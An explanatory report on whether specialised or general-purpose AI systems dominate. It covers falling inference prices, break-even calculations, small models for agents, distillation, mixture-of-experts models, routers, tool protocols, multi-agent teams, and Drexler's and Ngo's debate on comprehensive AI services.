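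*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a later and broader study, found a much slower fall. It combined 21,024 list prices with 4,605 benchmark scores and estimated that the price of a given capability across the market fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. All of the fall came in 2025.

The prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year. Most of the gain came from new models that were more capable than older ones at similar prices. A single new model, GPT-5 nano, accounted for 43% of the largest monthly fall, in September 2025. A company therefore has to keep switching models to benefit, and retest its software each time.

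The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI followed the cheapest way to reach one score, while Zhu averaged over models of all capability levels. But when Zhu followed only the cheapest model above a given capability level, the price still fell by just 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level. The period probably matters too, because Epoch AI's figures include the first years of the market, when prices had further to fall.

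Contamination may exaggerate the falls in cost by inflating the scores of new, cheap models. Zhu found signs consistent with this in six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Without those six, the estimated fall was only about 30% a year, and under two of three statistical treatments the data were consistent with no fall.

### Price per completed task

A lower price per token does not always make a task cheaper. If a new model costs half as much per token but generates three times as many tokens, the task costs 50% more. Reasoning models often generate more tokens because they work through a problem before answering.

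Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) allowed for this in *The Price of Progress* by multiplying prices by the number of tokens that models used on whole benchmarks. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year among the models that offered the best value. They say this is lower than most of Epoch AI's figures because they counted the extra tokens, left out the earliest years and included far more models. The rate also varied with difficulty. On the science questions, it was 31-fold for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

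Zhu could not establish any fall in cost per completed task, and withdrew the per-task result from an earlier version of the study. The data had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months. Zhu also cites a 2026 estimate by Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu could not test this estimate because the per-task data covered only 14 of the 87 models behind it.

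| Source | What it measures | Period | What $1 of work costs a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Tokens from the cheapest model with a given score | To early 2025 | $0.001 to $0.11 |
| Zhu | Tokens, adjusted for capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | $0.60 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run with a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | $0.10 to $0.20 |
| Emberson and Roodman, cited by Zhu | The cheapest way to a given performance | Since 2023 | $0.08 |
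| Zhu | A completed task, adjusted for capability | April 2025 to July 2026 | Not established |

Using the best model has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Developers pay for training once, but extra reasoning adds to the cost of every request, which the philosopher Toby Ord sees as a lasting burden. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the cost of reaching any particular level of capability falls quickly, so the burden may not last. This is more reassuring for a company whose task stays the same than for one that always wants the latest model.

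The cost of using general-purpose models now varies widely. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) ran the same basic data-analysis agent (a system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools) with different models, and priced it at the rates of 6 October 2026. It cost $8.46 per task with GPT-6 Astra and at most $0.055 with the Chinese model GLM, about 150 times less. The comparison does not adjust for the quality of the results, but it suggests that g in the break-even formula should be the price of the cheapest general-purpose model that does the job well enough, because a specialist that costs less than Astra may still cost more than GLM.

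A model that is cheap per attempt can still be expensive per success. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, notes that the cost of reaching a fixed score is finite only for a model that can reach it. For a model that succeeds some of the time, the average cost of a success is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate, as long as attempts are independent and someone can recognise failures. A small model that costs $0.02 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $0.04 per success, compared with about $0.11 for a large one that costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds 95% of the time. But if a person has to check each attempt at a cost of $1, the small model costs $2.04 per success and the large one about $1.16.

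Cost averages also have to come from real use. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that token use in coding tasks varied widely between problems and between runs, and that using more tokens did not raise success rates.

### How long the saving lasts

The studies' different rates of decline lead to very different decisions about whether to build a specialist. Suppose that the general-purpose price falls steadily, the specialist's cost per request stays the same, and the company switches back once the two are equal. The company then recovers its building cost only if it handles at least this many requests a year:

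V = F × k / (g − s − s × ln(g/s))

Here k is the yearly rate of decline in natural logarithms, which is about 0.51 for a 40% fall and 1.61 for a fivefold one. With the same costs as before ($300,000 to build, and $0.010 against $0.001 per request), the results are:

| Yearly fall in the general-purpose price | Time until it matches the specialist's cost | Requests needed each year |
|---|---|---|
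| 40% | 4.5 years | 23 million |
| Fivefold | 1.4 years | 72 million |
| Tenfold | 1 year | 103 million |

A company with 50 million requests a year should therefore build the specialist if prices fall at Zhu's rate per token, but not if they fall at the rate Gundlach and colleagues measured per benchmark run. The table somewhat understates the case for specialists, because better chips and software would lower their running costs as well. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall in prices to better algorithms, some of which would also make a specialist cheaper to run.

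### Small models for agents

The best-known economic argument for specialised models comes from *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025), which argues that small models are good enough for many of the requests that agents make, and are cheaper and easier to adapt to those requests. The paper defines a small model as one that runs on a common consumer device fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 included most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

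Belcak and colleagues favour small models for agents mainly because agents use very little of what a large model can do. An agent that books meetings may send a model thousands of nearly identical requests to extract a date from an email. It also needs each answer in one exact format, or the next piece of software will fail, and a small model fine-tuned on that format may be more dependable than a large one. They estimate that serving a model with 7 billion parameters involves 10 to 30 times less delay, energy and computation than serving one with 70 to 175 billion.

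Belcak and colleagues work at NVIDIA, which sells AI chips for personal computers and data centres, and two of the small model families they cite are NVIDIA's own. The company gains if more firms train and run their own models, but its interest is mixed because large models also need its chips.

The evidence that small models could do most of this work is thin. Belcak and colleagues looked at three open-source agents and estimated that small specialised models could reliably handle 60% of the requests in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% in Cradle, which operates computer programs through their screens. These estimates are judgements about what the agents do, and testing them would require replacing the models, running the agents on the same tasks and comparing the success rates.

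Errors accumulate over an agent's steps. A small model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes all 12 steps of a task correctly in 78% of runs, compared with 94% for a model that is right 99.5% of the time. Moving most requests to a small model can also save only a small share of spending. If the small model can handle 60% of requests, but these are short and account for 25% of the bill, running them at a tenth of the price saves only 22.5% of the total.

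Belcak and colleagues concede that large models could remain cheaper because providers serve so many customers from the same machines. A server rented for $2,000 a month costs $0.001 per request if it handles 2 million requests that month, but $0.02 if it handles 100,000, which is twice the general-purpose price in the earlier example. They consider the question unsettled and say the answer depends heavily on the case.

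Independent results support the narrower claim about simple, repetitive tasks. The small models that sorted financial headlines and hospital requests beat much larger ones after training on suitable examples. But a small model can also be general-purpose. A company that uses GPT-5 nano, for example, gets much of the saving without training a model. An agent can also use both sizes, sending only its difficult requests to a large model.

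### Distillation

Distillation is a common way to make a small model good at a task. A large "teacher" model answers many examples, and the developer trains a small "student" model to imitate it. In the simplest version, the student learns from the teacher's written answers. In another, it learns from the teacher's probabilities, with this penalty for each token:

penalty = −Σ p × ln q

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and Σ sums over all possible tokens. The penalty is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. If the teacher gives "late" 70% and "damaged" 25% for a customer's complaint, the student learns that "damaged" was a reasonable second choice, which it could not learn from a single correct label.

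Belcak and colleagues describe how a company could shift work from a large model to small ones in an agent it already runs. The company records the agent's requests and the large model's replies, removes personal information and groups similar requests. It then fine-tunes a small model for each group, using distillation where that helps, and repeats the process as the work changes. They suggest that 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough for fine-tuning, which may take only a few hours of computing.

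*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that developers can cut the computation per answer about tenfold by spending 10 to 100 times more on training, through distillation and by training small models for longer than usual. The extra training is worthwhile for a model that answers billions of requests, but not for one that answers only thousands.

General-purpose developers can make the same trade and recover the cost over more requests. Distillation helps a company build a cheap specialist, but it also helps the teacher's developer sell a cheap general-purpose model that competes with it. The specialist still needs a good teacher, so its success would not make general-purpose models unnecessary.

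### Exclusive data, privacy and speed

Exclusive data can lengthen a specialist's lead. If a lift manufacturer holds 20 years of its own fault records, a general-purpose developer cannot train on them, however large its next model is. But the manufacturer could let a general-purpose model search the records without training it further. Exclusive data is therefore a strong reason to build some kind of specialised system, but a reason to train a model only if training works better than searching. Training probably works better for patterns in vibration readings, but may well not for repair manuals.

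Some organisations specialise because they can't send their data elsewhere. A hospital may run a model on its own computers to keep patients' records in the building. Belcak and colleagues mention stronger control of data as an advantage of small models, but warn that personal details left in the training data could leak from one user's account to another's. The hospital can also run a general-purpose model with open weights on its own computers. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within about a year, so privacy alone is becoming a weaker reason to give up general ability.

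Speed is a more lasting reason than price to use small models, which answer sooner and work offline. A car that needs to brake for a child cannot wait for a reply from a distant data centre or depend on a phone signal, however cheap tokens become. For such uses, a large general-purpose model is rarely an option at any price, so the break-even formula matters less than whether a small model is accurate enough.

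### What firms buy

Companies' purchases show how they weigh these advantages. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied usage records from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service, and OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use many companies' models. More firms were using several models than before, but most still concentrated their use on one. The researchers interpret this as firms trying out alternatives rather than relying on a permanent mixture. Across the market, no single model led in every kind of use.

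Firms weigh capability as well as price when they choose a model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence: How Firms Buy and Sell AI*, a 2026 journal article by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, reports that open-source models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones. Firms used falling prices to move to more capable models, according to a passage quoted by asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, a German-language newsletter. The median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 at the end of the year. Firms that keep upgrading are less likely to buy a small specialised model that does one fixed task cheaply.

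Lower prices also increased use. Demirer and colleagues estimate a short-run price elasticity just above one, so a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10% and leaves spending about the same. A company may therefore reach the break-even volume for a specialised model sooner than its current use suggests, though the same price cut makes that model less worthwhile.

These records understate specialised AI because they cover only requests to models sold online. They omit a fraud detector that a bank runs itself, and they don't distinguish an assistant for lawyers from an ordinary chatbot if both call the same model. Another passage from the article, which asator quotes in *KI ist anders*, describes the applications built on these models as still in their infancy, "except for a few industries". Under Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory, much of the gain from general-purpose models should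 eventually appear in those applications.

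## Building AI systems from separate modules

A company can combine a large general-purpose model with small specialised ones. For example, the general-purpose model might read customers' emails while a small purpose-built model checks each payment for fraud. How well such combinations work depends on modularity, which means dividing a system into parts that connect through fixed interfaces, so that engineers can change each part separately. AI can be modular inside a single model, between models, and between agents and their tools.

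### What makes a design modular

*The Architecture of Complexity*, by the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1962), gives the classic account of "nearly decomposable" systems, whose parts have strong internal connections but only weak connections to one another. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The cubicles in a room reach the same temperature within hours, but temperature differences between rooms last for days. You can therefore predict a cubicle's temperature a few hours ahead while almost ignoring the other rooms.

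Simon illustrated the advantage with two watchmakers, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he stops to answer the phone. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten groups into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch, so an interruption costs him only the group in his hands. If each part carries a 1% chance of interruption, Tempus finishes about 44 of every million watches he starts. Simon estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. (The exact figure is nearer 2,000, because Simon undercounted the time Hora spends on the groups he completes.)

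Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark applied similar ideas to the computer industry in *Design Rules* (2000). They define a module as a unit whose elements are strongly connected to one another and weakly connected to elements in other units, so modularity is a matter of degree. On the podcast *The Innovation Show*, Baldwin defined a design rule as an explicit constraint that lets people who had no part in the original design make compatible products. For instance, the standard shape of a plug lets a firm make lamps without consulting the electricity company.

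*The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) values a modular design as a set of options, since a firm can try a new version of any part and keep the old one if the new one is worse. Suppose that new versions of two parts are each equally likely to add 10 to a product's value or subtract 10. If the firm can replace the parts separately, it keeps only the improvements and gains an average of 5 per part, or 10 in total. If it has to replace both together, it gains only when both are improvements. That gain is 20 and has a one in four chance, so the average is 5. Modularity is therefore worth 5 in this example, minus the cost of creating the interfaces and running separate experiments.

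### How a mixture-of-experts model works

Many large language models already contain parts called experts. In an ordinary language model, each layer includes a feed-forward network, a block of parameters that processes one token at a time. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that block with many smaller ones (the experts) and adds a router. For every token, each such layer goes through four steps:

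1. The router gives each expert a score.
2. It selects the few experts with the highest scores.
3. It converts their scores into weights.
4. The selected experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights.

The formula is:

y = Σ gᵢ × Eᵢ(x)

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is its weight, which is zero for every expert that the router did not select. Suppose four experts get scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the router selects the top two. The usual conversion makes each selected expert's weight proportional to e raised to the power of its score, which gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the two experts' outputs are 10 and −2 (real outputs are long lists of numbers), the layer's output is 0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × (−2), about 6.8.

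A mixture-of-experts design saves computation. The models in *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) have 14 billion parameters but use only about 1 billion for each token, because each layer runs 8 of its 128 experts at a time. The design does not save memory, because all 128 experts must stay loaded in case the next token uses them.

Developers usually train the experts and the router together, and they do not assign subjects to the experts. They add a penalty for uneven use, because otherwise the router may send some experts almost no input.

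### What the experts specialise in

*The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that most subject domains relied on nearly the same group of experts, although the word "expert" suggests that one handles law and another biology. Wang, Xu and colleagues sorted exam questions from 57 subjects into nine domains. For each pair of domains, they divided the number of experts heavily used in both by the number heavily used in at least one of them. The average across three models was about 0.87. For comparison, two groups of eight experts that share seven score 7/9, or 0.78. They call the shared group a "standing committee" and suggest that it handles grammar and the structure of reasoning, while less-used experts hold knowledge of particular subjects.

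That figure may be too high. By default, they recorded the router's choices only at the last token of each question. If the questions all end with the same word or symbol, that alone could make the choices similar.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found that experts do specialise, but in tasks much narrower than whole subjects. They had a language model label hundreds of experts from the passages on which each had the most effect, and a second model test the labels on new passages. A typical task was closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. An expert like that is active mostly in technical documents, but it does not specialise in mathematics as a subject.

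Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, explain part of the disagreement by looking at the individual neurons inside experts. In each of six models, they identified the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most to each domain of text, such as medicine or code. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15–24%. Random choice would give about 6%. These models therefore do specialise by domain, but the neurons for each domain are spread over many experts that also serve other domains.

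Some users may want to run only the part of a model that does mathematics. When Wang, Bhagia and Min kept only the quarter of experts most relevant to a subject in a standard mixture-of-experts model, its score fell by about 10 percentage points. They then trained a second model, EMO, requiring all the tokens in a document to choose their experts from the same limited pool, such as 32 of the 128. Because most documents are about one subject, experts that are used together come to specialise in the same subject without anyone labelling the data. With a quarter of its experts, EMO lost only about 1 point, and with an eighth it lost about 3.

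The complete EMO model scored 0.8 to 1.9 points below the standard one on four of five groups of tests. That is a small loss for a model whose parts work separately, but both models are small and weak by current standards, and nobody has shown that the loss stays small at the size of a leading commercial model.

### Joining experts after separate training

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) lets different organisations train experts for a shared model without sharing their data. Each data owner copies the feed-forward networks of a public model and trains the copies on its own data to form a new expert, while the originals and the rest of the model stay frozen. The owner also trains a small piece of the router that identifies text suited to the new expert. The developer then combines the experts by putting them side by side and stacking the router pieces.

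The frozen public model acts as a design rule. All the owners train their experts to work with it, so the experts also work reasonably well with one another. When Shi and colleagues left out this coordinated training, the combined model's average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

| Model | Average score on 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Code expert alone | 27.5 |
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Mathematics expert alone | 42.5 |
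| Joint training with the same compute and half the data | 46.3 |
| FlexOlmo, after a final adjustment of the router | 47.8 |
| Joint training with twice the compute and all the data | 51.5 |

Separate training did slightly better than joint training at equal compute. Joint training did 3.7 points better when it used all the data, but it needed twice the compute. An organisation that can pool its data and has the extra compute therefore still has a reason to train everything together, though this isn't an option for a hospital that can't legally share its records.

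FlexOlmo's parts are also independent in Simon's sense. When Shi and colleagues removed an expert trained on news, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks barely changed. A publisher could therefore withdraw its expert when a licence expires, without anyone retraining the rest of the model.

*Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) extends the method to the later stages in which models learn to follow instructions, but reports that freezing all the shared layers in those stages made the experts significantly worse. It therefore relaxes this restriction and trains the router on examples from every domain after joining the experts. Both changes give up some of the independence that made separate training attractive.

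### Routers and cascades between models

Routing also works between complete models. This kind of router reads a request and chooses which model will answer it. A cascade instead sends the request to a cheap model first, tests the answer, and passes the request to a more expensive model if the answer fails.

Two early systems made cascades and routing well known. *FrugalGPT*, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), was a cascade in which a small trained model scored each answer's reliability. It matched GPT-4 on some tests at up to 98% lower cost. *RouteLLM*, by Ong and colleagues (2024), trained routers on people's preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, and in some cases more than halved the cost without lowering quality. The models in both studies are now obsolete, but using a cheaper model when its answer is good enough still saves money.

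Suppose that a small model costs 1 per request and a large one costs 20. The small model handles 70% of requests, and the other 30% go on to the large model. Every request pays for the small model, so the average cost is:

1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7

That is 65% less than using the large model for everything. A perfect router would cost slightly less, at 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 6.7, because difficult requests would skip the small model.

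Everything depends on the test that accepts or rejects the small model's answers. Suppose that the small model is right on 70% of requests, and that the large model is right on all of those and on nine-tenths of the rest, or 97% overall. If the test itself costs nothing, the results are:

| Acceptance test | Requests sent on | Average cost | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 30% | 7 | 97% |
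| Accepts half of the wrong answers | 15% | 4 | 83.5% |
| Rejects half of the right answers | 65% | 14 | 97% |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 21 | 97% |

The fault in the second row is the dangerous one because a manager who looks only at cost would see an improvement. Cost falls from 7 to 4, but the share of wrong answers rises from 3% to 16.5%. Excessive rejection is easier to notice because it raises costs. Cascades therefore work better where there is a reliable automatic check, such as code that has to pass tests. They are less suited to legal or medical advice, where recognising a bad answer may be as hard as writing a good one.

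The incentive to use a cascade has grown as the price gap between models has widened. If GLM could handle 70% of the data-analysis tasks in *Same Context, Different Agents*, and the test for which tasks to pass on were perfect, a cascade from GLM to GPT-6 Astra would cost about $2.59 per task, less than a third of the cost of using Astra alone.

Routers also make mistakes that lower performance. Shi and colleagues used a language model to send each question to one of several separate specialist models. Their two versions averaged 40.8 and 40.0, less than the 42.5 they would have got from sending every question to the mathematics expert. On mathematics, that expert scored 50.4, but the routed systems scored only 41.5 and 21.5, so many questions evidently went to the wrong model. FlexOlmo's router doesn't have to choose one expert for a whole question, because it can mix several experts and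 choose again in every layer.

OpenAI released the best-known commercial router with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to OpenAI's system card, ChatGPT combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the need for tools and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI trained the router partly on records of when users switched models themselves. On the first day, a fault in the router sent requests to the wrong model, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that this had made GPT-5 seem far less capable. In December 2025, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had removed automatic routing for users of its free and cheapest paid plans, who would get the fast model unless they chose otherwise.

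GPT-5's router switched between two general-purpose models to control how much computation the system used, rather than to match queries to subject specialists. A modular system therefore doesn't need to contain any specialised models.

### Tool calls and shared protocols

A language model cannot look up today's exchange rate by itself, but it can use a tool that can. Its instructions describe each available tool and the inputs that tool needs. To use one, the model writes a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and values for its inputs, such as "convert", "200", "GBP" and "JPY". The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then either makes another call or answers the user.

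Tool calls are a narrow interface. A model can call a currency converter without any information about how it works, and the converter's owner can rewrite it completely as long as the inputs and outputs keep the same form. The tool can be a calculator, a search engine or another AI system, such as a purpose-built weather model.

Without a common standard, connecting 10 assistants to 50 tools could take as many as 500 connections. With a standard, each assistant and tool needs only one connector, or 60 in total. Anthropic released such a standard, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025. Google also introduced the Agent2Agent protocol that year, for messages between agents. These protocols are design rules in Baldwin's sense, but they fix only the form of a message. Two agents can both follow the protocol even if one writes "03/04" to mean 3 April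 and the other reads it as 4 March.

### When several agents help

Developers can also divide a task between several agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, compared single agents with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents work alone and software combines their outputs. In centralised teams, one agent assigns the work and checks it. In decentralised teams, all the agents can message each other. Hybrid teams have a central agent but also allow some direct messages between the other agents.

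The experiments covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the revised study includes 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark. Each team used copies of the same model and had the same tools as the single agent, with a similar limit on total work. The table shows the relative change in the average score.

| Task | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
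| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Across all the tasks and teams, the average change was −0.3%, so adding agents is no general way to improve a system.

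Records of the agents' actions show why the results were so extreme. A financial question splits easily into parts, so one agent can read the news, another can read the company's official filings and a third can assess the effects on its operations, before a fourth combines their findings. Making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps, each of which depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another, and spent much of its limited budget on messages about them.

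Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to make results worse where a single agent already scored above about 45%. This is a useful warning but has exceptions, such as office tasks, where the single agent scored 62.9% and decentralised teams still did slightly better. On results it had not been fitted to, their full statistical model accounts for only about 37% of the variation, although it predicted the best arrangement in 87% of cases. The software and command-line results are also less certain than the others, because each combination was tested on only 20 tasks.

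They report that independent teams amplify errors 17-fold, compared with about fourfold for centralised teams. These figures are estimates, based on token use, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The teams failed tasks only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

Larger teams of agents also spend more effort on communication. Four agents have 6 possible pairs, and eight have 28. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured this in teams building web applications. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose beyond that. Total token use rose throughout, so a firm concerned with its total bill may well want fewer than eight agents.

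### How errors accumulate over many steps

Errors accumulate across the steps of a modular system, as they do in an agent run by a small model. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). But separate steps also provide places to check the work, as Hora's groups of parts did. Suppose a check after each step catches 80% of failures, never rejects good work, and allows one retry. Each step then succeeds 98.8% of the time (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988), and all ten succeed about 89% of the time.

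Frequent checks also save work. If a perfect check comes only at the end, the system has to repeat all ten steps after any failure and needs an average of 16.7 steps to finish. With a perfect check after each step, it needs 10.5 on average.

These calculations assume that the checker notices mistakes the worker missed. A model that misreads a contract may misread it again when it checks its own summary. A different model, or ordinary software such as a program that recalculates every total, is more likely to catch the mistake. This is one of the better reasons to combine different kinds of AI, even when one of them is better at the whole task.

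### When separate parts are worth the cost

Modularity is most valuable when some parts of a system change much faster than others. General-purpose models improve within months, but a hospital's records system may last for decades. If a fixed interface connects them, the hospital can try a new model and return to the old one if results get worse, which is the option Clark and Baldwin describe. The interface also makes it easier for the hospital to change suppliers if one raises its prices.

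Separate parts are also easier to inspect. Simon gives the example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Opening it by trying complete combinations takes about fifty billion billion attempts on average, but if each dial clicks at its correct setting, it takes only about 500. An engineer who can test a search tool, a calculator and a language model separately has a similar advantage over one who sees only the final answer. Tool calls leave a readable record, so the engineer can see whether a wrong total came from the wrong numbers or the wrong calculation.

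Modules inside a model are harder to inspect. Herbst and colleagues found that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are more likely to respond to a single concept than neurons in ordinary models, and that the difference grows as the router selects a smaller share of the experts. This makes the models easier to study, but an expert is still harder to replace than an external tool such as a calculator.

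The main drawback of dividing work among several agents is lost context. A single agent can refer back to everything it has read, as long as the text fits within its context limit. When agents divide the work, each has to summarise its information in messages to the others. An agent that reads a 50-page lease and sends on a five-line summary may leave out a clause that seemed unimportant, and the agent drafting the tenant's letter will not receive it. Kim and colleagues consider this loss unavoidable in systems with several agents.

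Training modules separately can also prevent useful learning, because a fixed interface stops the parts from adapting to one another as they could if trained together. FlexOlmo's 3.7-point deficit is one measure of this loss, though part of the deficit comes from using less compute. The deficit is tolerable if separate training gives access to data that nobody could otherwise use, but it is much harder to justify when one firm owns all the data and wants the best possible score.

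It therefore makes sense to divide a system where little information has to pass between the parts. A currency converter needs only an amount and two currency codes, so separating it from the language model loses nothing. A writer and an editor working on the same novel need to share almost everything about it, so splitting their work between two agents would probably make the book worse.

### Whether a modular system is a win for specialists

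Modular systems make it harder to judge whether specialised or general-purpose AI dominates, because one product can contain both. In an assistant for a drug laboratory, for example, a general-purpose model might read the researchers' questions, call AlphaFold 3 to predict how a molecule binds to a protein, and write a report. The accuracy comes from AlphaFold 3, so the specialised model leads on performance. The general-purpose model may still lead on the other two measures of dominance, because the assistant is built on it and most of the spending may go to it.

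One way to estimate how much each part contributes is to replace a specialised part with the best general-purpose alternative, and vice versa. If the laboratory replaced AlphaFold 3 with a chatbot's guess, the predictions would probably be useless. If it replaced the general-purpose model with a fixed program that runs the same analysis every morning, the results might be just as good, in which case the model was mainly a convenience. But if the researchers ask a different question every day, no fixed program could replace it. Drexler's account of AI as a collection of services, in which broad ability comes from many narrower systems, therefore needs an explanation of what coordinates those systems.

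The number of agents in a system does not show how many specialised models it contains. Ten agents with titles such as "tax adviser" and "auditor" may all be the same model with different instructions, like the hundred hospitals' assistants. Kim and colleagues' gains in financial analysis came from teams of this kind, so they are evidence for dividing up the work, not for training specialised models.

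Mixture-of-experts models are also weak evidence for specialised systems, because the developer trains and sells the whole network as one product, and a standard model loses much of its ability when most of its experts are missing. Some of their neurons respond to particular subjects, though, which fits Goldfeder and colleagues' description of specialisation inside a single system. FlexOlmo is stronger evidence, because separate owners train its experts for particular subjects. But its code expert, used alone, scored well below the public model on average, and became useful for general work only as part of the combined model.

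## Whether specialised systems form separate ecosystems

FlexOlmo's experts have different owners and data, but they all depend on one public model. The same can be true across industries. Assistants for lawyers and assistants for programmers have different customers and rarely compete, yet many of both run on the same few language models.

An ecosystem here means a group of AI systems and the things that sustain them: training data, base models, software tools, benchmarks, firms, buyers and rules. The fewer of these things two fields share, the more separate they are. Shared base models matter most, because improvements, price rises and faults spread through them. If OpenAI withdrew a model, many legal and programming assistants would need a replacement, but AI weather forecasts would be unaffected.

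### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, made the fullest case for a world of many bounded systems. Writing at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, he argued against the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent with its own goals. In his alternative, "comprehensive AI services", each service does a bounded task on request, such as translating a document or designing an engine part.

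Drexler separates developing an AI system from using it. A translation service doesn't need to contain the machinery that built it, just as a car doesn't need to contain a car factory. Developers can spend enormous computing power on building a system, test it thoroughly, and then run a stable version. They can also pool experience from every copy. A fleet of self-driving cars can provide millions of miles of training data a day, far more than one car could.

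General ability then belongs to the whole collection of services. The collection can eventually cover every task, even if no single service does, because some services develop new ones. If a hospital needs a system that nobody has built, these development services interpret the request, suggest designs, build and test the system, and monitor it in use.

In this account, services need not be agents. Some may be agents with a set task, but Drexler sees little benefit in putting every ability into one system that acts on its own. Separate services can also check each other's work. One might design a bridge while another, from a different developer, looks for faults in the design. He doesn't claim that services are safe, since criminals or people trying to build a dangerous general agent could use them.

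A bounded task can still require broad knowledge. Drexler points out that a translator would benefit from knowing history, psychology and chemistry. His account therefore allows a specialised service to be built on a broadly trained model, as most adapted models and configured systems are.

### Ngo's objections

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had discussed the idea with Drexler several times, replied in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He was sympathetic to the claim that services would replace people in most mentally difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system, but he expected unified agents to overtake the services eventually.

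One reason is that many tasks are hard to split into separate parts. While writing his reply, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on a lot of background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. Developers could let the services learn for themselves how to work together, but people might then not know what each one does, and Drexler's account requires each service to have a known task. The teams of agents that did worse than a single agent at Minecraft are a small example of the difficulty.

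Ngo also observed that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If a hundred services all need to understand English and plan ahead, it would probably be more efficient to combine them. A combined system that learned new tasks quickly would also need less retraining.

Ngo expected commercial pressure to push people out of decision-making. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, the company has no reason to keep them. Narrow systems might then merge into one that makes decisions in pursuit of an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value. Even without a merger, some system has to assign work to the services, and it would need broad knowledge and long-term plans. Ngo's overall objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

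### Foundation models and the move to agents

Ngo's point about shared faculties has proved the most important. Matthew Barnett, another AI researcher, argues that Drexler's report overlooked foundation models, the broadly trained models that developers adapt for many uses. Developers pay once for the knowledge that tasks share, then cheaply adapt the model to each further task. Barnett concludes that a few firms will supply the base models from which most AI systems are built. He still expects specialised versions, because they can be cheaper to run.

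Drexler reconsidered his report in 2023. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He also accepted that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. But he noted that people still give general models bounded roles through fine-tuning and prompts. He now thinks generality makes specialisation easier.

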